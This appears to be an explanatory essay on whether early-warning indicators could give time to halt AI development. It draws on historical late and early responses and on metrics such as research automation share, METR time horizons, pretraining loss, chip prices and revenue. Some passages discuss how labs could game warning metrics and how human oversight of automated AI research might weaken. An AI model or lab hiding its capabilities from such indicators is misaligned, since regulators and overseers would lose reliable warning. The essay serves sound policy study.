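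Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested a signal more strictly. The ability was continuing a repeated sequence, and the signal was a part of the model that looks back one word, which the ability depends on and which forms earlier in training. In 30 small models, the signal gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training, compared with 50 steps for the best rule based on the loss. It raised no false alarms in 15 models that could not learn the ability. But in an artificial language where looking back one word was useful for other reasons, it raised a false alarm in all ten models that could not learn the ability. Combining the signal with a measure of the model's behaviour solved this problem.

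If a 15% warning held for an ability that appeared at the end of a three-month run, the lab would have about two weeks' notice. That might be enough, because a lab can stop its own training run much faster than governments can stop an industry. Howe lists the obstacles to getting such a warning with the largest models. For most of the abilities people worry about, nobody knows which internal part to watch. Labs also train each large model only once, and have no versions without the ability on which to test for false alarms.

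### Acting before the evidence is complete

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) assume that clear warnings often won't come in time. They compare AI to other complex systems, such as epidemics and financial markets, where feedback loops and chains of failures make the outcome hard to predict. Regulators may not understand such a system properly until it is too late to do much about it.

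They therefore want regulators to act early and on a large scale, to keep adjusting the rules, and to set thresholds that incomplete evidence can trigger. For example, a regulator might tighten safety standards when a test's first results show a dangerous ability, without waiting for the final report. They also point out that the case for a drastic measure can weaken as evidence builds. Closing a border, for example, does the most good before a disease has spread, when people know least about it.

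Their main argument is that in a system where harm spreads, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of acting early often grows only steadily. If a fault doubles the number of systems it affects every month, after six months it affects 64 times as many. Requiring extra safeguards six months early means working under them for six more months.

This argument works well for safeguards, the example given, but is less convincing for a halt. If r is above 1 and one country stops while another continues, the disadvantage to the country that stops multiplies too. A halt that included every leading country would avoid that problem, though the delayed benefits would still count against it.

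Kolt and colleagues think open-ended standards, which leave room for judgement, may be better than detailed rules about what evidence should trigger action, because nobody can foresee every case. The lake experiment favours fixed triggers, since the researchers who prevented an algal bloom had chosen theirs in advance.

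## What happened when people waited for a threshold in the past?

Governments have often had to choose between acting on incomplete evidence and waiting for more. Canadian ministers faced that choice over cod, British ministers over Covid-19 and NASA's managers over a rubber seal on the space shuttle, and all of them acted late. But governments signed a treaty to protect the ozone layer before scientists had finished proving the danger, and in 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came. The same four questions apply to each case: what the signal was, when people had it, how long a response took, and why they did or did not act.

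### Cod: catch rates that stayed high

*The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery, 1992), a briefing for Canada's parliament, reports that in the century before 1950, fleets off Newfoundland and Labrador took about 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year without obvious harm. Foreign trawlers then helped push the catch to 800,000 tonnes in 1968, and ten years later it was down to 139,000. Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast in 1977, which gave the fish a chance to recover, but it then subsidised its own trawler fleet. Hakai Magazine's *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* describes a model in which careful management from 1977 could have sustained catches of around 200,000 tonnes a year.

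Inshore fishers, most of them in small boats, were the first to notice trouble. Their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, and they questioned the official view that the stock was growing. But the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000 tonnes over the same years, so the total looked healthy.

Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium* explains that scientists estimated the number of cod largely from commercial catch rates. Those rates can stay high while the stock shrinks, because cod gather in dense shoals and trawler crews seek them out. Suppose the catch rate varies with the cube root of the stock. An 80% fall in the stock would then lower the catch rate by only 42%. If that fall took ten years and better equipment also raised each boat's catch by 5% a year, the catch rate would end up only about 5% lower.

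Fishers with traps and fixed nets can't chase shoals in the same way, and their catch rates fell much further. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* reports declines of 40% for traps and 75% for gillnets between 1980 and 1991.

By January 1989, government scientists had concluded from longer records and better statistics that the cod stock was much smaller than they had thought. They advised a quota of 125,000 tonnes. The fisheries minister set it at 235,000, partly to "minimize job losses", and Canadian and foreign boats together took 253,000. In March 1990 an independent panel called for an urgent cut in fishing. The minister accepted its principles but refused to lower that year's quota any further. The estimated weight of spawning cod fell from about 400,000 tonnes to around 100,000 in the four years to 1992, and the government closed the fishery that July.

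Ministers had clear advice three and a half years before they closed the fishery. They could change a quota within weeks, but the fishery supported about 31,000 jobs, and they did not want to be responsible for losing them. *In cod we trust* (Forward, 2026) recounts that the closure then eliminated around 30,000 jobs almost immediately. A smaller quota in 1989 might not have saved the cod stock. International scientists who reviewed the data in June 1992 could not explain why it had fallen so fast, and unusually cold water may have contributed.

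European boats were also catching northern cod just outside Canada's zone. The European Community argued that nobody could justify a ban there while Canadians fished the same stock inside. In September 1992, two months after Canada closed its fishery, the Community agreed for the first time to stop fishing the stock for the following year. Supporters of a unilateral AI pause might find this somewhat encouraging, but the Europeans were giving up little, because their catch in the first four months of 1992 was already two-thirds lower than a year earlier.

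The Canadian government announced a two-year closure of the northern cod fishery that lasted 32 years. In June 2026, the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) declared the stock healthy for the first time since 1992. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) had already objected that officials had lowered the line for "critically depleted" and raised their estimate of the stock. Oceana said the same amount of fish would have counted as critical a few years earlier. After more than three decades of study, people still disagree about where the threshold is.

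### Covid-19: a lost month

Britain had its first warning of Covid-19 before the virus had spread far at home. By early 2020 scientists knew that it was causing many more serious cases in China than the official figures showed and had reached other countries. Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, called February 2020 "a lost month" in the inquiry's *Module 2 Report* of November 2025. All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80% of the population would catch the virus.

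British officials had a poor picture of how far Covid-19 had already spread because they could test so few people. By 13 March, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, it was clear that cases were several times higher than earlier estimates. The blog julesandjames (2023) quotes Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, as telling the Inquiry that Britain was "much further ahead in the pandemic than we realised". The official death toll that day was about ten, but people who die of Covid-19 usually do so weeks after catching it, so a low toll did not mean that few people had the virus.

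The Inquiry also found that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want Britain to be the first country to abandon containment, according to Hugh Pym, the BBC's health editor. Whitty thought it best to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. The Inquiry judged this "the wrong approach".

On 16 March the government advised people to avoid contact with others, and on 23 March it ordered a lockdown that nobody had planned for. Modelling suggests that locking down one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by 48%, or about 23,000. That estimate assumes people would have obeyed the order just as well a week earlier, when the danger was harder to see.

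The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which does not recommend lockdowns, found that milder restrictions might have made one unnecessary if governments had introduced them soon enough (*Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). It also found that a lockdown was already unavoidable by the time anyone in government first considered it. The last safe moment to rely on milder restrictions had therefore passed before ministers began to discuss a lockdown.

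Better evidence about Covid did not make the UK's governments act faster in 2020. In March they took ten days to order a lockdown after learning the true scale of the epidemic. By autumn they had more tests, better data and months of warning about a second wave. The Welsh government was advised on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, and began a two-week lockdown 18 days later. In England, scientific advisers proposed a short lockdown in late September, but the government waited until 5 November. Scotland, however, quickly imposed strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

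### Challenger: survival as proof of safety

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the two solid-fuel boosters on NASA's space shuttle, keeping hot gas inside. From 1981 onwards, engineers who examined used boosters sometimes found that gas had eroded a ring or leaked past it. On 28 January 1986, a joint failed on one of the shuttle Challenger's boosters, and all seven people on board died.

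NASA had several chances to stop the Challenger flight. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems* describes up to five successive briefings at the Marshall Space Flight Center on the boosters, followed by another at headquarters. But because every earlier flight with a damaged O-ring had succeeded, managers came to treat the damage as acceptable.

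Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman, a physicist, replied that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. A new bridge has no safety factor, even if it stays up, when its normal load cracks a beam a third of the way through.

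He also found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. The flight record was weak evidence for choosing between these estimates. All 24 earlier missions had returned safely, which had a 79% chance of happening if the engineers were right and an almost 100% chance if the managers were. The record therefore favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.3. Even with a risk of 1 in 25, NASA would have had a 38% chance of 24 safe returns. It eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles.

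A series of AI releases without a disaster is similarly weak evidence that the next release will be safe. It may be weaker still if the next model is more capable than any before it, because its developers have no experience with models that capable.

On the morning of Challenger's launch, the air was about 2°C, outside the range of NASA's experience. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned the night before that cold could stiffen the rubber rings in the booster joints and cause a disaster. Company executives and managers at NASA's Marshall centre rejected a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of the centre. During the argument, people looked only at flights with damaged rings and saw damage at both warm and cool temperatures. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later plotted the undamaged flights as well, which made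 the pattern obvious. Rings had been damaged on all four flights with joints at 17°C or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer flights.

Managers could have acted on this signal by waiting a few days for warmer weather, and they had known about the damage for more than four years. They needed to ask the engineers to show that the launch was safe, not to respond faster. Instead, the engineers felt that they had to prove it was unsafe.

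### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone.

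The case for going further then seemed to weaken. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the figure to between 2% and 4%. Anyone relying on this estimate to decide when to act would have seen less reason to act while a hole was opening in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

Scientists missed the hole at first. Joe Farman's team at the British Antarctic Survey saw unusually low ozone readings in the early 1980s, but suspected their old instrument and brought in a new one to check. They published in May 1985, after October ozone levels at their station had fallen by about a third. A NASA satellite had recorded the same loss, but its software flagged readings that low as probable errors. When NASA's researchers looked into the flagged data in 1984, they compared them with a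 ground station at the South Pole, which was reporting normal ozone. The station's figures were wrong. (A popular version of the story has the computer deleting the data, but it only set them aside.)

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, before scientists had established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. Researchers were flying a plane through the hole that same month, and they published the measurements that pointed to chlorine only after the signing. The negotiators relied on the older theory, which predicted that chlorine would keep building up as long as emissions continued.

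They also made the treaty easy to revise. Regular scientific reviews let countries agree to a full phase-out in 1990 and move its date forward in 1992. Limits on trade with countries outside the treaty gave those countries a reason to join, and poorer countries got ten extra years to comply.

DuPont, the largest producer, promised in advertisements in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health by damaging the ozone layer, but it did not say what evidence would count. In early March 1988, almost three years after Farman's paper, its chief executive told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. About three weeks later, after a major scientific review had found losses beyond Antarctica, DuPont announced that it would phase out production. It kept its promise thirteen years after making it, when the treaty already bound its competitors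 too. Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic changed its mind also does not specify what evidence would count.

NASA scientists later simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover by about 2066. This is the clearest success of the five, but the hole had already formed when governments signed. They succeeded partly because the damage was slow and reversible.

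### Swine flu: a pandemic that never came

In early 1976 a new flu virus infected about 230 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. It resembled the virus blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed some 675,000 Americans. Most younger people had no immunity to the new virus. Drug companies needed months to make enough vaccine, so if officials had waited to see the virus spread before ordering it, they would then have had to wait months more for the vaccine.

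David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, argued that the government could better tolerate wasted spending than needless deaths. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate everyone in the country. Experts' private guesses at the chance of a pandemic ran from about 2% to 20%. Under the halt rule, acting at 2% makes sense if the programme would prevent a loss at least 49 times its cost, while at 20% the loss need only be four times the cost. Preparing a vaccine was a reasonable bet, since the initial budget was $135 million and the programme might prevent a repeat of the 1918 pandemic.

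But the virus did not spread beyond Fort Dix, and the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak. Vaccination began anyway in October. In December officials suspended it because some people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 100,000 people who received it, or roughly 400 in all. Some of those patients died, and Sencer lost his job.

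Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the affair for the government in 1978. They criticised officials for combining the decision to make the vaccine with the decision to give it to everyone, and for never agreeing what evidence would make them reconsider. Some experts had suggested making the vaccine and storing it unless a second outbreak occurred. That would have preserved most of the protection at much less risk, though doctors would have had to vaccinate people very quickly once the virus reappeared.

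### Why waiting can look safer than it is

John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested whether people understand how slowly some dangers respond to action. They gave 212 graduate students at MIT a short, non-technical description of climate change, taken from a report by the UN's climate panel. At the time, people were adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere about twice as fast as oceans and plants removed it. The students saw a graph in which the carbon dioxide in the air gradually levelled off, and sketched the emissions that would produce that result.

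The amount in the air stops rising only when emissions fall to the rate of removal, but 84% of the students drew lines that broke this rule. Most thought the amount could level off while emissions stayed above removal, which is like expecting the water in a bath to stop rising while the tap runs faster than the drain. Many seem to have matched the shapes of the two lines, assuming that if the amount in the air levels off, emissions need only level off too.

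Someone who makes this mistake will think that waiting does little harm. Suppose a tap adds 10 litres a minute to a bath and the drain removes 5. A person can reduce the tap's flow by only 0.1 litres a minute each minute. Bringing the flow down to 5 takes 50 minutes, and the bath gains another 125 litres while they do it. If the bath holds 200 litres, they have to start by the time it is three-eighths full, and it will overflow if they wait until it is half full.

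Canada's government made a similar argument in 1990 when it refused the panel's advice to cut the cod quota again, pointing out that it had already cut the quota by 25% since 1988. But a smaller catch still shrinks the stock if boats take more fish than the stock replaces. The same applies to some quantities that matter for AI. If governments halved the rate at which companies install new chips, the world's total computing power would still grow.

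The experiments measured how people reason about graphs, and Sterman and Booth Sweeney inferred the link to policy. Someone who draws the right curve might still prefer to wait because of the cost of acting or distrust of the forecast. The mistake is also hard to correct. In *Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (Xie, Hurlstone and Walker, 2018), groups did better than individuals on the same task, but the researchers note that earlier attempts to fix people's reasoning had not reliably improved it.

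### Were the warnings obvious only afterwards?

A sceptic could object that anyone can find ignored warnings by starting from disasters. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas in Nepal. Those who were told the outcome rated it as more predictable than those who weren't. Readers of accident reports also know the outcome. Boettiger and Hastings showed that starting from known collapses can mislead statistical analysis too, because populations that had collapsed by chance seemed to have shown warning signs.

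Before the Challenger accident, for example, O-ring damage had appeared on seven missions, and all seven crews came home. Anyone who took the damage as a sign that the next flight would fail would have been wrong seven times in a row. Feynman's criticism still holds, because he took the damage as evidence that NASA did not understand the joint, not as a prediction of a particular explosion. Engineers could have reached the same conclusion before the accident. The advice to halve the cod quota doesn't depend on hindsight either, because scientists gave it at the time.

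A fair comparison must also include false alarms. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms for the European Environment Agency's 2013 report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. They found only four in which regulators had acted against a danger that turned out not to justify the action: swine flu, the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a maize disease. In many of the other cases, the danger was real or scientists had not settled the question, and in some, regulators had not acted.

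Hansen and Tickner's list contained 88 cases that critics of regulation had complained about, and a case counted only if regulators had acted. They would not have counted a predicted catastrophe that everyone ignored and that never happened. Their finding of four false alarms is therefore good evidence that critics exaggerate how often regulators overreact, but weak evidence of how often people who predict disasters are wrong.

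Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) opened with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over", and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. In effect, Ehrlich was saying that the last safe moment had already passed. Farmers then raised their harvests faster than the population grew, and famines killed a small fraction of the number he expected. Acting on his prediction could have done great harm, because he supported a proposal to deny food aid to countries it classed as beyond saving, including India.

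Ehrlich later argued that his warning had helped to prevent the famines he predicted. Some warnings do help to prevent the harm they describe, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which ones were false alarms. If the Montreal Protocol had come ten years earlier, there might have been no ozone hole, and some people would now cite CFCs as a false alarm.

### What separates timely action from late action

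The governments that acted on ozone were not quick. Measured from the first usable signal, they took longer than anyone else in these cases.

| Case | First usable signal | Main response | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | January 1989, advice to cut the quota to 125,000 tonnes | July 1992, closure | 3.5 years |
| Covid-19, first wave | About the end of January 2020, evidence from China | 23 March 2020, lockdown | 7 weeks |
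| Challenger | November 1981, first ring erosion | None before the accident in January 1986 | More than 4 years |
| Ozone | June 1974, Molina and Rowland's theory | September 1987, treaty | 13 years |
| Swine flu | February 1976, Fort Dix outbreak | October 1976, vaccination | 8 months |

Governments could take thirteen years to respond to ozone depletion because the danger grew slowly, but seven weeks was too long when infections were doubling within days. If the main danger from AI is gradual dependence, governments might have time to agree on something like the Montreal Protocol. If it is an intelligence explosion of the kind Kokotajlo expects, they might be too late even if they act as fast as they did in March 2020.

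In the late cases, people also relied on indicators that could look fine while the danger grew. Trawlers kept cod catch rates high by finding the remaining shoals, Britain's few tests missed most infections, and every safe landing made the shuttle look more reliable. Some ozone indicators were misleading too, but chemists had explained how the harm would happen before anyone measured it, so governments did not have to wait for the measurements. Such theories can be wrong, as they were when officials in 1976 feared the return of the 1918 virus and when Ehrlich predicted mass famine.

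What people stood to lose by acting only partly explains whether they heeded warnings. Ministers setting cod quotas feared losing tens of thousands of jobs, whereas a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and could develop substitutes. But NASA could have avoided the Challenger disaster by briefly delaying the launch, and its managers still refused. In both the cod and Challenger cases, the people giving the warning had to overturn a plan already under way. More evidence did not always help them. The cod scientists' advice became clearer in 1989, but the minister still set the quota at nearly twice the level they wanted.

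The ozone treaty began with a partial cut and a timetable for reviewing it, so governments could sign before they agreed on how bad the danger was. The swine flu programme was not divided into stages, and officials found it hard to stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit for new technologies follows the same principle as the treaty. This approach would suit AI only if the first step slowed development enough to leave time for the second.

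Five cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most, since there are more differences than cases. The cases were also chosen because they were already famous. They can still disprove some sweeping claims. They show that governments sometimes act before the proof is complete, that a clear warning from their own scientists does not guarantee that they will act, and that acting on a false alarm can injure people. But they are no basis for estimating how often a warning about AI will turn out to be right, because nobody has counted the warnings that people safely ignored.

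## Which measures of AI progress could give lead time?

Cod catch rates gave poor warning because they hardly changed until most of the fish had gone. A useful indicator of AI progress has to change well before the threshold, and by enough for people to notice. People also have to measure it often. If the indicator doubles every three months, a yearly report can miss four doublings, a sixteenfold rise.

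The people who could order a halt need to see the indicator too, and labs keep many of the best figures private. The indicator also has to be hard to game. A lab may report a number honestly for years while nothing depends on it, then find ways to keep it down once reaching a certain level would halt its work.

No measure available in late 2026 meets all four requirements. Labs see the most direct measures first and choose what to publish. Computing capacity is the easiest for outsiders to follow, but it reveals little about progress in software.

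### How much of the research AI already does

An intelligence explosion would begin with AI doing most of the research, so the obvious measure to track is the share it does now. Anthropic has published figures for this, which Chan and colleagues cite in their paper on the intelligence explosion. In March 2026, Anthropic's AI systems completed 1% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision, and by August the share was 26%.

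Those two figures are a weak basis for predicting a date. The share grew 26-fold in five months. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached 100% in October 2026, but it did not. A straight line, adding five percentage points a month, reaches 100% around November 2027. An S-shaped curve, which new technologies often follow as they spread, reaches 90% by about January 2027. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and got dates close to the straight-line estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Todd as expecting Claude, Anthropic's AI, to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly to do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

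The share can also look modest when a large acceleration is close. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in no time, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

At a share of 26%, this is only 1.35. It rises to 2 at 50% and to 10 at 90%. Suppose the tenfold pace is the point of no return, a halt takes a year, and the share follows the straight line. The halt would then have to start when the share is 30%, which the line reaches in September 2026, one month after Anthropic's latest figure. The formula is crude, because AI also helps people with the work they still do, and the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over.

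*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that could make up for one another's weaknesses. One is computing costs as a percentage of all research spending, which should rise as spending shifts from salaries to chips. Others track how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company employs, and what its AI systems may do without human approval. Some measure whether people can still supervise the work, for example by counting the errors that get past human reviewers. If AI made more of the important decisions while its output contained more errors, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

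Companies hold most of this information. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, but only a company can track its researchers' time or the errors in its code. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the sensitive figures to governments confidentially. Current rules either do not adequately cover the AI that companies use internally or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

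Outside inspectors can study a developer's internal research, but it takes time. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) describes how METR staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research between August and October 2026. They saw figures on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. The public learned much less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

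Nobody has agreed what level of automation should set off an alarm either. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both publish automation figures, but neither has proposed levels of those figures that would trigger limits. Anthropic does have a broader early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the company's models had already crossed that threshold in July.

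Asking staff how much AI helps them is quicker, but people seem to overestimate it. Anthropic's researchers said in February that Claude Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, and later put the gain from its successor, Mythos Preview, at about four times. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cites an outside estimate of 1.6 times for Mythos Preview, which he thought would speed up overall AI progress by only about 1.2 times. It also cites a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI had helped them.

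In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR objected to the small sample and the coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also asked Anthropic for indicators that would change earlier.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is easier for outsiders to follow. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records or estimates how long each takes a human expert. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time.

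METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, puts the more recent doubling time at about three and a half months. The estimate is four months using models from 2024 and 2025, and three using only those from 2025. The analysis also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because labs cannot keep expanding one stage of training so quickly.

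METR's January 2026 update confirmed that the trend had sped up, 15 months after the change began. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change in METR's data to October 2024. METR's first report, in March 2025, mentioned a possible acceleration but had only six data points to support it. A horizon that doubles every three and a half months grows about twentyfold in 15 months.

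METR also has limited staff, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements may come some time after a model's release, or not at all.

A more serious problem is that the tasks are becoming too easy for the models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the recent pace, horizons take more than a year to grow from the bottom of that range to the top. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that only 19 of the tasks would take a person longer than eight hours, and that the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. METR later gave Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least" 16 hours, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks.

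METR has since added much longer tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in their paper's title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure".

The choice of success rate also matters. Todd notes that Opus 4.6 was earlier estimated to complete 14-hour tasks half the time, but it reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about an hour. If task length doubles every three and a half months, going from one hour to 14 takes about 13 months. Two governments tracking the same models could therefore set the same alarm level in hours but raise the alarm a year apart because they used different success rates.

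Nobody knows which length of task is dangerous. It might be shorter than the natural guess of a year-long project, about 2,000 hours of work. Cotra argues that very long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, so once AI can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some systems might act as managers and divide a project of any size among the rest. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because someone still has to split up the project and keep the whole of it in mind. A commenter under Todd's essay similarly argues that a junior programmer who handles two-week tasks well cannot automatically lead a project with a million lines of code.

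This disagreement changes the lead time by more than a year. If AI's time horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every three to four months, it reaches 80 hours in seven to nine months and 2,000 hours in 21 to 28 months. Mythos Preview's true horizon may have been longer than 16 hours, which would shorten both times.

### Choosing what to try next

Research involves deciding which experiments are worth running, as well as doing long tasks. Chan and colleagues point out that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering, so they give little evidence of how well AI comes up with research ideas or chooses between them. In some tests, AI systems have outperformed human experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks.

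Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR gave models the more open-ended task of designing new AI evaluations, and that its own researchers found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

This weakness may arise because labs train models by rewarding success, which is much easier when a computer can check the answer quickly. A computer can quickly check whether an experiment improved a measurable result, but people may take months to find out whether a new evaluation is useful. AI may be close to taking over research if the work depends mostly on quick checks, but there may be more time if it depends on these slower judgements. In that case, the METR task is worth repeating with every new model. It is hard to game because a lab would have to produce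 something that METR's researchers wanted to use.

### How well a model predicts text

Labs have another measure that they can read before a model is finished: its loss at predicting text during pretraining, the first stage of training. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the lab averages this over many tokens. Perplexity expresses the same thing differently:

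perplexity = e^loss

A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on computer code that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the record. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity itself fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

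This apparent warning sign could have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a stock of unused computing power all at once. On this account, the fast decline in loss comes from working through that backlog and should end when the backlog is used up. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but thinks anyone who prefers a more dramatic explanation should rule it out first.

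The data may also be misleading. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays a worry that the older figures may not allow for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. OpenAI says it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that such flaws explain the whole pattern.

Even a perfect measure of loss would miss large gains in ability. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4, and its loss was about the same. In that time, models had learned to reason through problems step by step, mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards them for good answers. That loss misses such gains was one of three objections to relying on it from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives his figures in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026).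 GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, so it would have looked more capable by that measure, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's index of overall ability and o3 scored 149.

Kaplan also warned that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the playful example of an extremely capable model built never to use the letter Z, which would therefore predict ordinary text badly. Kaplan's other objection was that a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

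Kaplan (2026) still thinks loss is useful for research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, he says that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he published Anthropic's own curve. This may be the main strength of loss as a warning, because a lab's staff can follow it during a training run that takes months, before anyone has a finished model to test. But outsiders did not see the break in OpenAI's trend until November, nine months after it began.

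A fall in loss is also hard to convert into a date. Nobody knows how low loss can go, or what a model will be able to do at a given loss. Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had "predicted which capabilities would fall where".

Loss and tests of ability have diverged in both directions. Tests showed faster progress from 2024, while OpenAI's loss hardly moved. In 2026 loss began to fall quickly, while two indexes that combine many tests stayed on trend. The Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. If so, a better base model need not score much higher straight away. A government that acted on either kind of measure would have had an alarm in both periods, but none if it had waited for the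 two to agree.

### Chips, prices and revenue

Computing capacity largely meets the requirements that loss fails. A large data centre takes years to plan and build, needs a great deal of power, and is hard to hide. Anyone who counts construction sites and chip orders can estimate how much computing power companies will have a year or more from now. These estimates give lead time for any danger that requires much larger computers.

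A software-driven explosion may not require new data centres. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could already run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers if AI systems became good enough without costing more to run. If an explosion requires some minimum computing capacity, that capacity may already exist. Better algorithms also let labs do more with the same chips. Someone who watched only data centres would have missed the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

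How labs use their chips may be more informative than how many they have. As AI takes over research, a lab will probably devote more of its computing power to running AI systems for its own staff. Chan and colleagues include this share among their 14 measures, but companies would need a way to classify what their computers are doing before they could measure it.

The price of computing power is public, and it should rise if AI workers become more valuable, because companies would be willing to pay more for the chips that run them. In spring 2026 an H100, a widely used AI chip, rented for about $2 an hour. Todd reckoned that human-level AI could push the price towards an office worker's wage, about $50 an hour. Chip prices had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but they had just risen by 30% in four months. A lab would find it expensive to manipulate the price. But the price is hard to interpret,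 because a popular new coding product can raise demand for chips without making research any faster.

Todd's favourite indicator is revenue, because customers usually pay only for what they find useful. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of the increase in the growth rate came from Anthropic, the faster-growing company, making up more of the total. But labs use new models internally before they sell them, so in an intelligence explosion revenue would probably rise late.

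### Asking experts for canaries

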